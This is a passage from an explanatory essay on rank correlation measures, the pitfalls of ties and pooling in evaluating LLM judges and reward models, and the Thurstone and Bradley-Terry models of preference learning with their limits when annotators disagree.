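The same problem arises in comparing search engines. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, examined ranking the systems in TREC 8, a public evaluation of search systems, by judging only the top document each system returned. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.733 with the ranking based on the full judgments. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, so the best systems were closer to reverse order than to their order under the full judgments. Judging the top six documents raised the overall tau to 0.898, just below the 0.9 that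 researchers often treated as equivalence, but tau among the ten best systems was still only 0.156.

Their remedy, average-precision correlation, checks each option only against the options above it:

*τ*ap = (2/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *C*(*i*)/(*i* − 1) − 1,

where the sum runs from the second place to the last, and *C*(*i*) is the number of options above place *i* that belong above the option there. In BACDE, the option in second place is A, and the one option above it is wrong, so the four terms are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the result is 0.5. In ABCED only the last term falls short, at 3/4, and the result is 0.875. If mistakes are spread evenly over the list, the expected value equals tau.

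Rank-biased overlap measures how many options the tops of two lists share. Imagine a reader who starts at first place in both lists and, after each place, continues to the next with probability *p*. The measure is the share of options that she can expect the lists to have in common down to the place where she stops:

(1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*k* − 1) × *A*(*k*),

where *A*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* options that appear in both lists. It also works when the lists contain different options, as in the example in Towards Data Science's *RBO v/s Kendall Tau to compare ranked lists of items*, where friends each write down their five favourite episodes of a sitcom.

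*Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) extends the count of reversed pairs by letting the user weight each reversal. The weight can depend on the importance of the two options, their places in the list, or how different they are. For example, swapping two nearly identical search results should add little to the distance, even at the top of the list. The table applies these measures to the two guests. On the Kumar and Vassilvitskii distances, 0 means identical rankings and larger numbers mean more disagreement.

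| Measure | BACDE | ABCED | What the user must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 | that all pairs count equally |
| Average-precision correlation | 0.5 | 0.875 | which of the two rankings is the correct one |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | how far down the list readers go |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | the same |
| Distance weighted by place, if a swap costs 1 at the top and 0.5 at the bottom | 1 | 0.25 | the cost of a swap at each place |
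| Distance weighted by difference, if A and B are nearly identical (0.1) and D and E are not (1) | 0.1 | 1 | how different any two options are |

The last two rows put the guests in opposite orders, and the rankings don't show which row to use. *Using the weighted Kendall Distance to analyze rank data in psychology* (van Doorn, Westfall and Lee, 2021) took its weights from a research question. In an earlier study, people had recalled the order of six events on 11 September 2001. Anyone can work out that a tower collapsed after a plane hit it, so van Doorn and colleagues gave more weight to events that people could place only from memory. Two people who had each reversed two pairs then had distances of 1.25 and 3 from the correct order.

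When people list only their favourite items, we also have to decide how to count pairs whose order we don't know. If one person's four favourite drinks include Coke and Fanta and another person's include neither, we don't know which of the two the second person prefers. In an example by van Doorn and colleagues, the distance between two such lists is 11 if all unknown preferences count as agreements and 13 if they all count as disagreements.

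Giving more weight to the top of a ranking isn't always right for preferences. Rast's *Perspectival Disagreement* describes politicians ranking four responses to a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons. One politician ranks them in this order: sanctions, diplomatic pressure, a military threat, air strikes. A second swaps the first two, and a third swaps the last two. If we multiply each option's change of rank by 4 for first place, 3 for second, and so on, and add the results, the second politician is at a distance of 7 from the first, and the third is at a distance of 3. Yet the order of the last two may matter more, because air strikes would probably kill more people than a threat would.

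Even someone who will only use the top of a ranked list of restaurants needs more than the order. If she goes to B by mistake when she prefers A, she loses the difference in utility between them, which is very small if she likes them almost equally.

### Judging agreement by eye

There seems to be very little research on whether people's own sense of how far two rankings agree follows rho, tau or some weighted measure. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), in which participants ranked some options and then saw an AI system's ranking. The distance between the two rankings was only weakly related to how right participants judged the AI to be (a correlation of about 0.23 in magnitude), and not significantly related to how good they found its response. The footrule and the number of reversed pairs gave nearly the same results. These two distances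 had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, so the experiment could hardly have shown which is closer to people's judgment.

Psychologists know more about how people see correlation in scatterplots, where each dot shows two measurements. *Visualization as a stimulus domain for vision science* describes an experiment in which people chose the more correlated of two plots, or adjusted a plot until it looked halfway between two others. They noticed smaller differences when the correlations were high, and the correlation they perceived followed a logarithmic curve. Equal steps in the statistic therefore don't look equal, much as equal steps in sound intensity don't sound equal. The experiment used scatterplots and the Pearson correlation, so we can learn little from it about lists of restaurants.

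### From tau to pairs, and what ties do

Tau is easier to interpret than rho because it converts directly into a share of pairs. Without ties, every pair is either in the same order or in the opposite order, so *C* + *D* is the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy, the share in the same order, is *C*/(*C* + *D*). Since *τ* is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*),

pairwise accuracy = (*τ* + 1)/2.

A tau of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half, as two unrelated rankings would on average. However, readers need to check which definition a paper uses. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) uses the name Kendall's tau for the share of pairs on which the rankings agree, so 0.6 there means agreement on 60 per cent of pairs.

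Ties complicate the conversion. Suppose people rank four answers in the order ABCD, and an automatic evaluator gives them scores of 8, 8, 8 and 5. The evaluator orders three of the six pairs, all correctly, and ties the other three. Its result depends on how we count the tied pairs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, leaving out ties | 100% |
| Pairwise accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 75% |
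| Pairwise accuracy, counting a tie as wrong | 50% |
| Tau-a (ties stay in the denominator) | 0.5 |
| Tau-b (adjusts the denominator for ties) | 0.71 |
| Rho, giving tied answers their average rank | 0.77 |
| Chance of picking the best answer, if ties are broken at random | 33% |

For tau-b, *LexRubric* (2026) gives the formula

*τ*b = (*C* − *D*)/√((*C* + *D* + *T*₁)(*C* + *D* + *T*₂)),

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one ranking or only the other. In the example this is 3/√(3 × 6). The conversion to pairwise accuracy still works for tau-a if each tie counts as half right, since (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

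*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends tau-b over tau-a, which may understate agreement when there are ties. Adjusting for ties is reasonable if the tied options are equally good. But if people prefer A to B and the evaluator can't tell them apart, the tie is a failure, and adjusting for it makes the evaluator look better than it is. Ties can also lower a correlation when there is no disagreement, as *Eye of Judgement* (2025) warns about rho in small samples. The evaluator in the example can't get above 0.77 with three tied answers, even though it never contradicts the human order.

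Breaking ties at random makes little difference to the correlation over a long list. *Street-Level AI* (2025) randomly broke ties between households with the same needs assessment score ten times, and every pair of the resulting rankings had a rho above 0.98. But even when the correlation is high, first place can change often. If ten of 100 households tie at the top, two rankings that order those ten at random have an average rho of about 0.999, but they put different households first nine times out of ten.

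People's judgments contain ties too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. Dropping tied votes discards the judgments of people who saw no clear difference. For a closely matched pair of models near the bottom tenth of the range, the winner's margin was 0.133 when the analysis dropped ties and 0.105 when it counted each tie as half a vote for each model. Counting the ties raised the number of votes needed to detect the winner reliably from 186 to 300.

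### What a good correlation can hide about an AI evaluator

Developers now use automatic evaluators to score far more AI outputs than people could read. Some evaluators are language models prompted to act as judges. Others are reward models, which learn from human judgments to give each output a numerical score. To check an evaluator, researchers usually correlate its scores with human scores or report its pairwise accuracy.

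A rank correlation stays the same if every score is too high by the same amount. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small language models gave scores that were on average 23 and 9.5 points above the human ratings. Their rhos with the human ratings were 0.26 and 0.30, and subtracting each model's average excess from all its scores would not change them. The excess does matter to anyone who accepts all outputs above a fixed score. The two models had a higher rho with each other, 0.48, so agreement between automatic judges doesn't show that they agree with people.

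Pooling answers to different prompts can make an evaluator look better at choosing among answers than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), the language model GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts got low scores for all their answers.

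The judge also used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so it gave both answers the same score in about 67 per cent of pairs. It agreed with the reference on 67.6 per cent of the pairs where its scores differed, but on 55.2 per cent of all pairs if ties count as half right. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Choosing by its scores achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

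Much of the problem was the rating format. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge which answer was better cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and raised the share of the possible gain from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Some of these pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. The reference scores came with the data, so the experiment doesn't directly measure agreement with people. The gap between 0.47 and 0.27 is still a good reason to compute a correlation for each prompt and then average them, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does.

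Averaging tau across prompts also hides how the errors are distributed. An average of 0.6 could mean that the evaluator gets 80 per cent of pairs right for every prompt, or that it ranks four prompts out of five perfectly and reverses the order for the fifth. *Cheems* (2025) suggests also reporting the exact-match rate, which is the share of prompts for which an evaluator gets every pair right. If each prompt has ten pairs and an evaluator always gets one of them wrong, its pairwise accuracy is 90 per cent and its exact-match rate is zero.

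Near-ties raise the question of scale type again, because a pairwise measure counts reversing two almost equally good translations as much as preferring a terrible one to an excellent one. DiIanni and Deutsch studied this with automatic translation metrics. One was deliberately limited to the translation itself, without the original text or a reference translation, so it could measure fluency but hardly accuracy. On English–German data it ranked 6th of 26 metrics by a form of pairwise accuracy that includes ties. It fell to 16th when they instead correlated the sizes of the differences between translations of the same text. On an earlier set of English–German data, second and third rounds of human annotation ranked 5th and 8th by pairwise accuracy, but 1st and 2nd by the correlation of differences.

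These results favour using the differences, as long as the differences in the human scores are meaningful. The scores subtract 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so a correlation of differences treats one major error as exactly as bad as five minor ones. A single extreme score can also distort this correlation more than pairwise accuracy. If people have only said which of two outputs is better, there are no differences in human scores to correlate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) doubts that such data imply a true numerical reward rather than only an order, and therefore measures a reward model's errors on pairs.

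Two other methods give near-ties special treatment. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), the main annual contest for translation metrics now uses "soft pairwise accuracy" to score how well metrics compare whole translation systems. This measure accounts for the statistical certainty of each difference, which reduces the penalty for reversing two systems that the data can barely separate. It doesn't account for the size of the difference, since even a trivial difference becomes certain with enough data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes questions with several correct answers. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This compares distances between the model's scores, but people only have to sort the answers into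 correct and incorrect.

**Merging people's rankings** can hide disagreement among them. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) combined five raters' rankings into the single order that reverses the fewest of their pairwise preferences. The raters agreed fairly well with one another, so this consensus was a sensible standard. The best of three AI judges had a tau-b of only 0.117 with it, which would mean agreeing on about 56 per cent of pairs if there were no ties. But suppose three raters give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each of these orders reverses four of the raters' pairwise preferences, and no other order reverses fewer, so the choice of consensus is arbitrary. An evaluator that ranks them ABC would get a tau of 1 if the consensus were ABC and −1/3 if it were either of the others.

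One person's ranking can also be an unreliable standard. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, people ranked the same items in two sessions, and the average rho between a person's two rankings was 0.27. If the sessions differed only through independent random errors, even an evaluator that ranked the items exactly by each person's lasting taste would reach a correlation of only about √0.27, or 0.52, with either session. For judgments this changeable, a correlation of 0.4 with people's rankings could be close to the best any evaluator can do.

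## Turning repeated choices into scores

People who rank the same items twice often contradict themselves, which limits how well any evaluator can match them. But how often they contradict themselves also indicates how strongly they prefer one item to another. If a guest picks the fish over the soup 99 times in 100 but the fish over the pasta only 55 times, she probably likes the pasta nearly as much as the fish, and the soup much less. Statistical models can turn such frequencies into scores with definite gaps between them, without anyone having to say how much better one option is. Developers commonly use one of these, the Bradley-Terry model, to train reward models.

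### Distance from confusion

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He proposed that the apparent excellence of, say, a handwriting specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and that someone prefers specimen A to specimen B whenever A seems better at that moment. People will therefore confuse two specimens more often when their values are close. If the fluctuations follow normal distributions,

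*S*A − *S*B = *x* × √(*σ*A² + *σ*B² − 2*rσ*A*σ*B).

Here *S*A and *S*B are the typical values, *σ*A and *σ*B are the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and *r* is the correlation between the fluctuations. The number *x* is the proportion of choices for A, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.67 for 75 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent.

Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing that makes apparent excellence follow a normal distribution, so he didn't claim to have discovered that it does. He called such a scale "at best an artificial construct".

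Nobody can solve the equations if every pair has its own correlation. Even with one correlation for all pairs, *n* specimens give 2*n* − 1 unknowns and only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 proportions, so an experimenter needs at least five specimens. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large. If the unit is the standard deviation of these fluctuations, the gap between two specimens is 1.414*x*. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling.

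In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example in which unequal gaps produce equal preference percentages. Specimen B fluctuates 1.5 times as much as A, and C 1.5 times as much as B. B lies above A by one of A's standard deviations, and C lies above B by one of B's. People then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 per cent of the time, although the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Case V would make the two gaps equal, much as Fechner did with just noticeable differences.

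### The Bradley-Terry formula

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the other main model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Paired Comparisons*, a later review by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sport among the fields that use paired comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects derivations of the model's formula, including a short one that I. J. Good published in 1955.

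Good's derivation uses odds. If someone prefers A to B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3. The key assumption is that odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Now pick any option R as a reference, and let *π*A be the odds of A over R. The odds of A over B are the odds of A over R times the odds of R over B, which is *π*A × 1/*π*B. So if P is the probability of choosing A over B,

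P/(1 − P) = *π*A/*π*B, and therefore P = *π*A/(*π*A + *π*B).

Taking logarithms, with *λ* = log *π*, turns the ratio into a difference:

log(P/(1 − P)) = *λ*A − *λ*B.

The *λ*s are the scores. Statisticians usually fit them by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. These values also make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The scores are finite only if, however we divide the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

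Thurstone's approach leads to the same formula if the fluctuations are independent and instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two fluctuations then follows a logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives the formula as a special case of a more general model of reward, and the formula holds only under particular assumptions about the distributions.

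### How the noise sets the spacing

Suppose someone prefers A to B 75 per cent of the time, and B to C 75 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the odds of A over C are 3 × 3 = 9, so she should prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. Under Thurstone's Case V, *x* is 0.674 for each step and 1.349 for both together, which corresponds to about 91 per cent. The table continues the chain, with each option preferred to the next 75 per cent of the time.

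| Steps apart | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Even if we knew the 75 per cent figures exactly, we would need about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for the difference between 90 and 91.1 per cent to reach two standard errors.

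The models differ more in the distances they give. For a pair that splits 99 to 1, the Bradley-Terry gap is log 99 = 4.60, and for a pair that splits 75 to 25 it is log 3 = 1.10, so the first gap is 4.2 times the second. With normal noise, the gaps are in the ratio 2.326 to 0.674, or 3.4. Both models are fitted to the same choices, so with only one pair of each kind, the relative size of the gaps depends on which noise distribution we assume.

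With more options, we could test the assumption. If the same noise affects every pair, whatever its shape, then options that each beat the next 75 per cent of the time are equally spaced, like the marks on the ruler in the theory of difference measurement. We could check how often people choose the worse of two options four steps apart. Bradley-Terry predicts about 12 such choices per thousand, and Case V predicts between three and four. Thurstone thought testing the shape of the noise might lead to the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. But the test requires thousands of repeated choices among suitably spaced options, and few lists of restaurants or AI answers contain such options.

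### What choices leave open

Adding 5 to every *λ* doesn't change the differences between scores, so the data can't determine the zero. Multiplying every *π* by 5 doesn't change their ratios, so the *π*s form a ratio scale. If one option has a *π* of 9 and another has a *π* of 1, the odds of choosing the first over the second are 9 to 1, but this doesn't mean the first is nine times as good. As with Torgerson's judgments of differences and ratios, subtracting *λ*s and dividing *π*s fit the choices equally well.

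The unit of the scores depends on how noisy a person's choices are. AI researchers often write the model in a form called "Boltzmann rationality", which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of imperfect choice in the field. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*βU*), where *U* is its expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices reveal only the product *βU*. If an annotator gets tired and her *β* halves, a pair that she used to split 75 to 25 will split about 63 to 37, exactly as it would if she cared half as much about the difference. Two people's scores therefore don't share a unit, even if the same formula produced them.

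The data used to train a reward model also usually don't determine how scores compare across prompts. The model scores an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, but annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. We can add one constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt, and a different constant for another prompt, without changing any predicted choice between answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the method's formula for the reward contains a term that depends only on the prompt, and that this term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's.

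These constants don't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but they do matter if someone compares rewards across prompts or accepts every answer above a fixed score. A poem with a reward of 4 needn't be better than tax advice with a reward of 2, because the difference may come from how the network generalizes rather than from any annotator's judgment. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators should also compare answers to different prompts. Those comparisons would fix the constants relative to one another, but only if people have some common standard for poems and tax advice.

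Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face more ambiguity. The Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities if we reverse the signs of both *β* and *U*. A diner who usually orders soup may like soup and choose well, or dislike it and reliably choose what she likes less. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out interpretations like the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may value apples more, or she may have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases.

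If a reward is a sum over many steps, comparisons of whole sequences may not show which step earned it. Suppose a robot always has to open a door before it can fetch coffee. Giving it 1 point for the door and 9 for the coffee produces the same total as 5 for each, so comparisons of completed trips can't distinguish the two ways of assigning points.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, which makes perverse explanations less likely. That seems reasonable, but the choice between explanations then rests on the assumption rather than the data. Likewise, the claim that comparisons identify a reward up to a constant depends on knowing the noise.

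### The extra dollar

Suppose someone choosing between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half the time. If the Paris trip comes with an extra dollar, she will always choose it over the same trip without the dollar. But the dollar will hardly affect her choice between Paris and Rome.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can describe these choices. Under the model, if she picks Paris with the dollar over plain Paris 99 per cent of the time, and plain Paris ties with Rome, then she must also pick Paris with the dollar over Rome 99 per cent of the time, but she picks it only half the time. If we fit the model to equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the best-fitting scores give Paris with the dollar an 81 per cent chance against plain Paris and a 68 per cent chance against Rome, far from the actual rates of 99 and 50 per cent.

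Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects explains the pattern. In it, a person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. Features that both options share make no difference. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give Paris and Rome distinctive features worth 1,000 each and make the dollar worth 1. The dollar is the only difference between the two Paris trips, so the trip with the dollar always wins, with a probability of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Against Rome, it wins with a probability of 1,001/2,001, or 50.02 per cent. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets of options, is a special case of elimination by aspects.

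Thurstone's full equation can also account for the effect of the dollar. Her feelings about Paris affect both Paris trips equally, so the fluctuations in the two trips' values have a correlation close to 1 and almost cancel. A tiny gap in value then produces a nearly certain choice. Rome's value fluctuates separately, so the same gap has little effect on a choice between Rome and Paris. Case V and Bradley-Terry cannot account for this difference because they treat the fluctuations as independent.

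The example breaks a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time must choose A over C at least as often as she makes either of the other choices. The person in the example ranks the three trips consistently, so her choices still satisfy the weak condition that Tversky tested with gambles. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review how well choices obey such principles and argue that many of the violations are related.

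Annotators may often face pairs like the two Paris trips, where the difference is easy to see but matters little. If one answer is a copy of another with a spelling mistake corrected, nearly everyone will choose the corrected copy. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair alone will score the corrected copy far higher, even though the correction would hardly affect whether people chose that answer over a completely different one.

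The dollar also serves as a small-improvement test, but forced choices can't show whether she finds Paris and Rome equally good or incomparable. If she chooses each city half the time, a Bradley-Terry model assigns them equal value in both cases.

### One comparison for each pair

The models were designed for repeated choices, which Chatbot Arena comes close to providing. According to Sun and colleagues, it compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so each model was in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In typical reward model data, annotators compare each answer with just one other answer, once. *N* answers therefore produce only *N*/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of *N* log *N*. For 100,000 answers, there would be 50,000 comparisons, when roughly a million are needed.

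The winner of each pair has won 100 per cent of the time, so a single pair doesn't show how large the gap is. The model has to learn this from other pairs, which it can do because it computes scores from features of the text and so gives similar answers similar scores. If polite answers beat rude ones in 75 per cent of a thousand otherwise similar pairs, the model can learn that politeness adds about 1.10 to an answer's score. The repeated choices therefore come from different pairs that the model treats as alike.

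Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the reward is a smooth function of known features and that training comes close enough to the best fit. The guaranteed rate can be very slow. With 100 features and one plausible degree of smoothness, the main term of their bound shrinks as *n*^(−1/51), so halving it takes about two quadrillion times as much data. Real networks probably do much better than this worst case, but if so, their success must depend on structure in the data that the theorem doesn't assume.

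Comparing each pair only once also encourages overconfidence, because a model can always improve its fit by widening the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, identity preference optimization, which aims for a fixed gap and penalizes going beyond it. This keeps the scores from growing without limit, but the developer chooses the size of the gap instead of measuring it.

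### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that developers who only want to find the best answer don't need Bradley-Terry, because any increasing function of the true reward would pick the same answer. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison, and using its prediction as the score. They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, and report that it was effective. The method requires fewer assumptions about noise than Bradley-Terry, and its scores aren't meant to measure how much better one answer is than another.

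However, many training methods use the distances between scores. Developers usually adjust a language model to earn high rewards without straying far from its original behaviour. In the standard formulation that Raheja and Pochhi describe, the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/*t*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the reward and *t* sets the penalty for straying. Suppose three answers were equally likely, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a *t* of 1. The best answer then gets a probability of 67 per cent. Changing its reward from 2 to 4 raises that probability to 94 per cent without changing the order. A developer who has learned only the order can select the best of several answers, but has no basis for choosing between these two probabilities.

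### When annotators disagree

Reward data usually come from many people. In the interpretation Sun and colleagues describe, each answer has one true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the annotator then chooses deterministically. The only randomness is in which annotator receives the question, so the "noise" that sets the unit of the reward is disagreement between people.

Thurstone saw the danger in this. He thought it safe to assume normal variation across a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three answers ABC, and the other 45 per cent rank them BCA. Everyone prefers B to C, while A beats each of the others with 55 per cent of the vote. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are:

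| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score, with A at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0 |
| B | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The model puts B first and predicts that it beats A 63 per cent of the time, although only 45 per cent of annotators prefer B to A. This happens because the model is fitted so that each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every other option, so it also has more predicted wins. The scores therefore rank options by their average win rates. This is also their order under the Borda count, the method that gave four phones scores from 1 to 4. In 2024 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell established a similar result for reward learning when annotators differ in ways that the model has no data on.

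One argument for B is that it is everyone's first or second choice, whereas 45 per cent of annotators like A least. But B's lead doesn't show that anyone strongly prefers it. If we remove C from the data, A beats B by 55 to 45, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other answers happened to be in the comparisons. The classifier that predicts whether an answer wins has the same weakness, because an answer's overall chance of winning is its average win rate against the answers it is compared with.

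Pairwise data may not even reveal that the group is split. If half the annotators rank three answers ABC and half rank them CBA, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all the annotators tossed coins. If each person judges only one pair, no amount of data can separate these cases, but asking each person to rank all three answers would. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so binary comparisons aren't enough.

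### Separating the consistent part from the cycle

Scores also hide cycles, whether in one person's preferences or in the pooled preferences of several people. Suppose we collect 20 choices for each pair of options, and A beats B by 14 to 6, B beats C by 14 to 6, and C beats A by 11 to 9. The Hodge decomposition, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues applied to rankings in 2011, splits these winning margins into a part that scores can explain and a part that is purely cyclic.

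| Comparison | Margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B over C | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C over A | 2 | −4 | 6 |

With three options, we add the margins around the circle, which gives 18, and assign a third of the total to each comparison. What remains fits scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The part that fits these scores accounts for only 18 per cent of the sum of the squared margins, a warning we would not get from the scores alone. When all pairs have equally many comparisons, these scores also put the options in Borda order.

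The split describes the data but does not show what produced them. These margins satisfy the triangle inequality (0.70 + 0.70 − 0.45 is less than 1), so a mixture of people with different transitive orders could have produced them.

The method called Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. Raheja and Pochhi describe its aim as finding a way of answering that people prefer at least half the time to any alternative. With the margins above, the solution gives A and C with probability 4/9 each and B with probability 1/9. B ranks second by score but appears least often here, because A beats it by a wide margin. In the example of the divided annotators, the method would always give A, since a majority prefers A to each rival.

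This method avoids forcing a cycle into an order, and adding an unpopular answer such as C can't take away A's majority over B. But someone who asks for advice about a flat may not want a lottery over three flats. The method also follows a bare majority, so it would give 45 per cent of the annotators their last choice every time.

### Several orderings

Another response is to fit several sets of scores. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a model that picks one of up to five orderings at random and then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to that ordering's scores. The model also allows some choices to be coin tosses. They mainly studied the choices of AI systems, but also fitted the model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare.

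The human data split into three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59 per cent, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 per cent, favoured law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third had 15 per cent. The second ordering reverses much of the first, which a single average would hide.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ordering with independent noise could explain the choices of seven language models. They measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity and rejected this explanation in nearly all cases. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, the person choosing between Paris and Rome also violates strong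 stochastic transitivity, even though she has only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

Their better evidence comes from a test in which they hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. Models with several orderings predicted as well as or better than models with one in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a task comparing the half-lives of isotopes. They report this test only for language models, so the figures of 59, 26 and 15 per cent for the human data are less secure.

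As the half-lives show, an extra ordering needn't represent different values. When comparing the populations of American cities, one language model put Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, although Denver is 19th. Extra orderings can come from confusion, so a developer who finds a minority ordering in annotators' choices would still have to ask those annotators what they meant.

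### One number or several values

Even a model with several orderings assumes that each one is complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people sometimes have no common scale for their values, a view Walasek and Brown share. Someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a secure country without political freedom may leave the two options unranked. Assigning each option a single number means that one must rank above the other or the two must tie.

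They also argue that a score leaves out a person's reasons. Two annotators may choose the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind. Their scores for this answer could be identical, but the annotators would probably disagree about a kind lie. A reward model trained only on the scores has no information about which reason will apply to new cases.

Their alternative has three stages. A person evaluates the options on each relevant value, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A computer model could give each option several scores or a range instead of a single score. If one answer's range is 2 to 5 and another's is 3 to 4, the model can record that neither is better. An assistant could then explain the trade-off or ask the user, whereas a model with single scores would favor one answer even if the difference were tiny.

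Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give the best reason for keeping a single number, which is that it is compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and offer little guidance about choices she has never faced. A score computed from an answer's features applies to any new answer and makes training simple. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions as approximations, and consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

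That condition seems more useful than a general verdict for or against scores. An assistant that must return one answer has to settle the trade-off at some point. Keeping separate scores postpones that decision so that the user's situation can affect the weights, whereas a single reward fixes them during training, partly according to how many annotators held each view and which answers they happened to compare. Fixing the weights in advance does little harm when the assistant is correcting spelling, but when a user wants advice about emigrating, the weights are most of what they need to decide.

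## What to ask the people whose preferences train AI systems

An annotator reads two answers to a question about how much of a painkiller an adult can safely take. One gives the right dose and the other gives three times as much. The developer could ask her which answer is better, how much better it is on a graded scale, what score each answer deserves, or how much money the correction is worth. Each question produces a different kind of measurement, which developers use differently in training.

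| Question | Possible answer | What the answer can support | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
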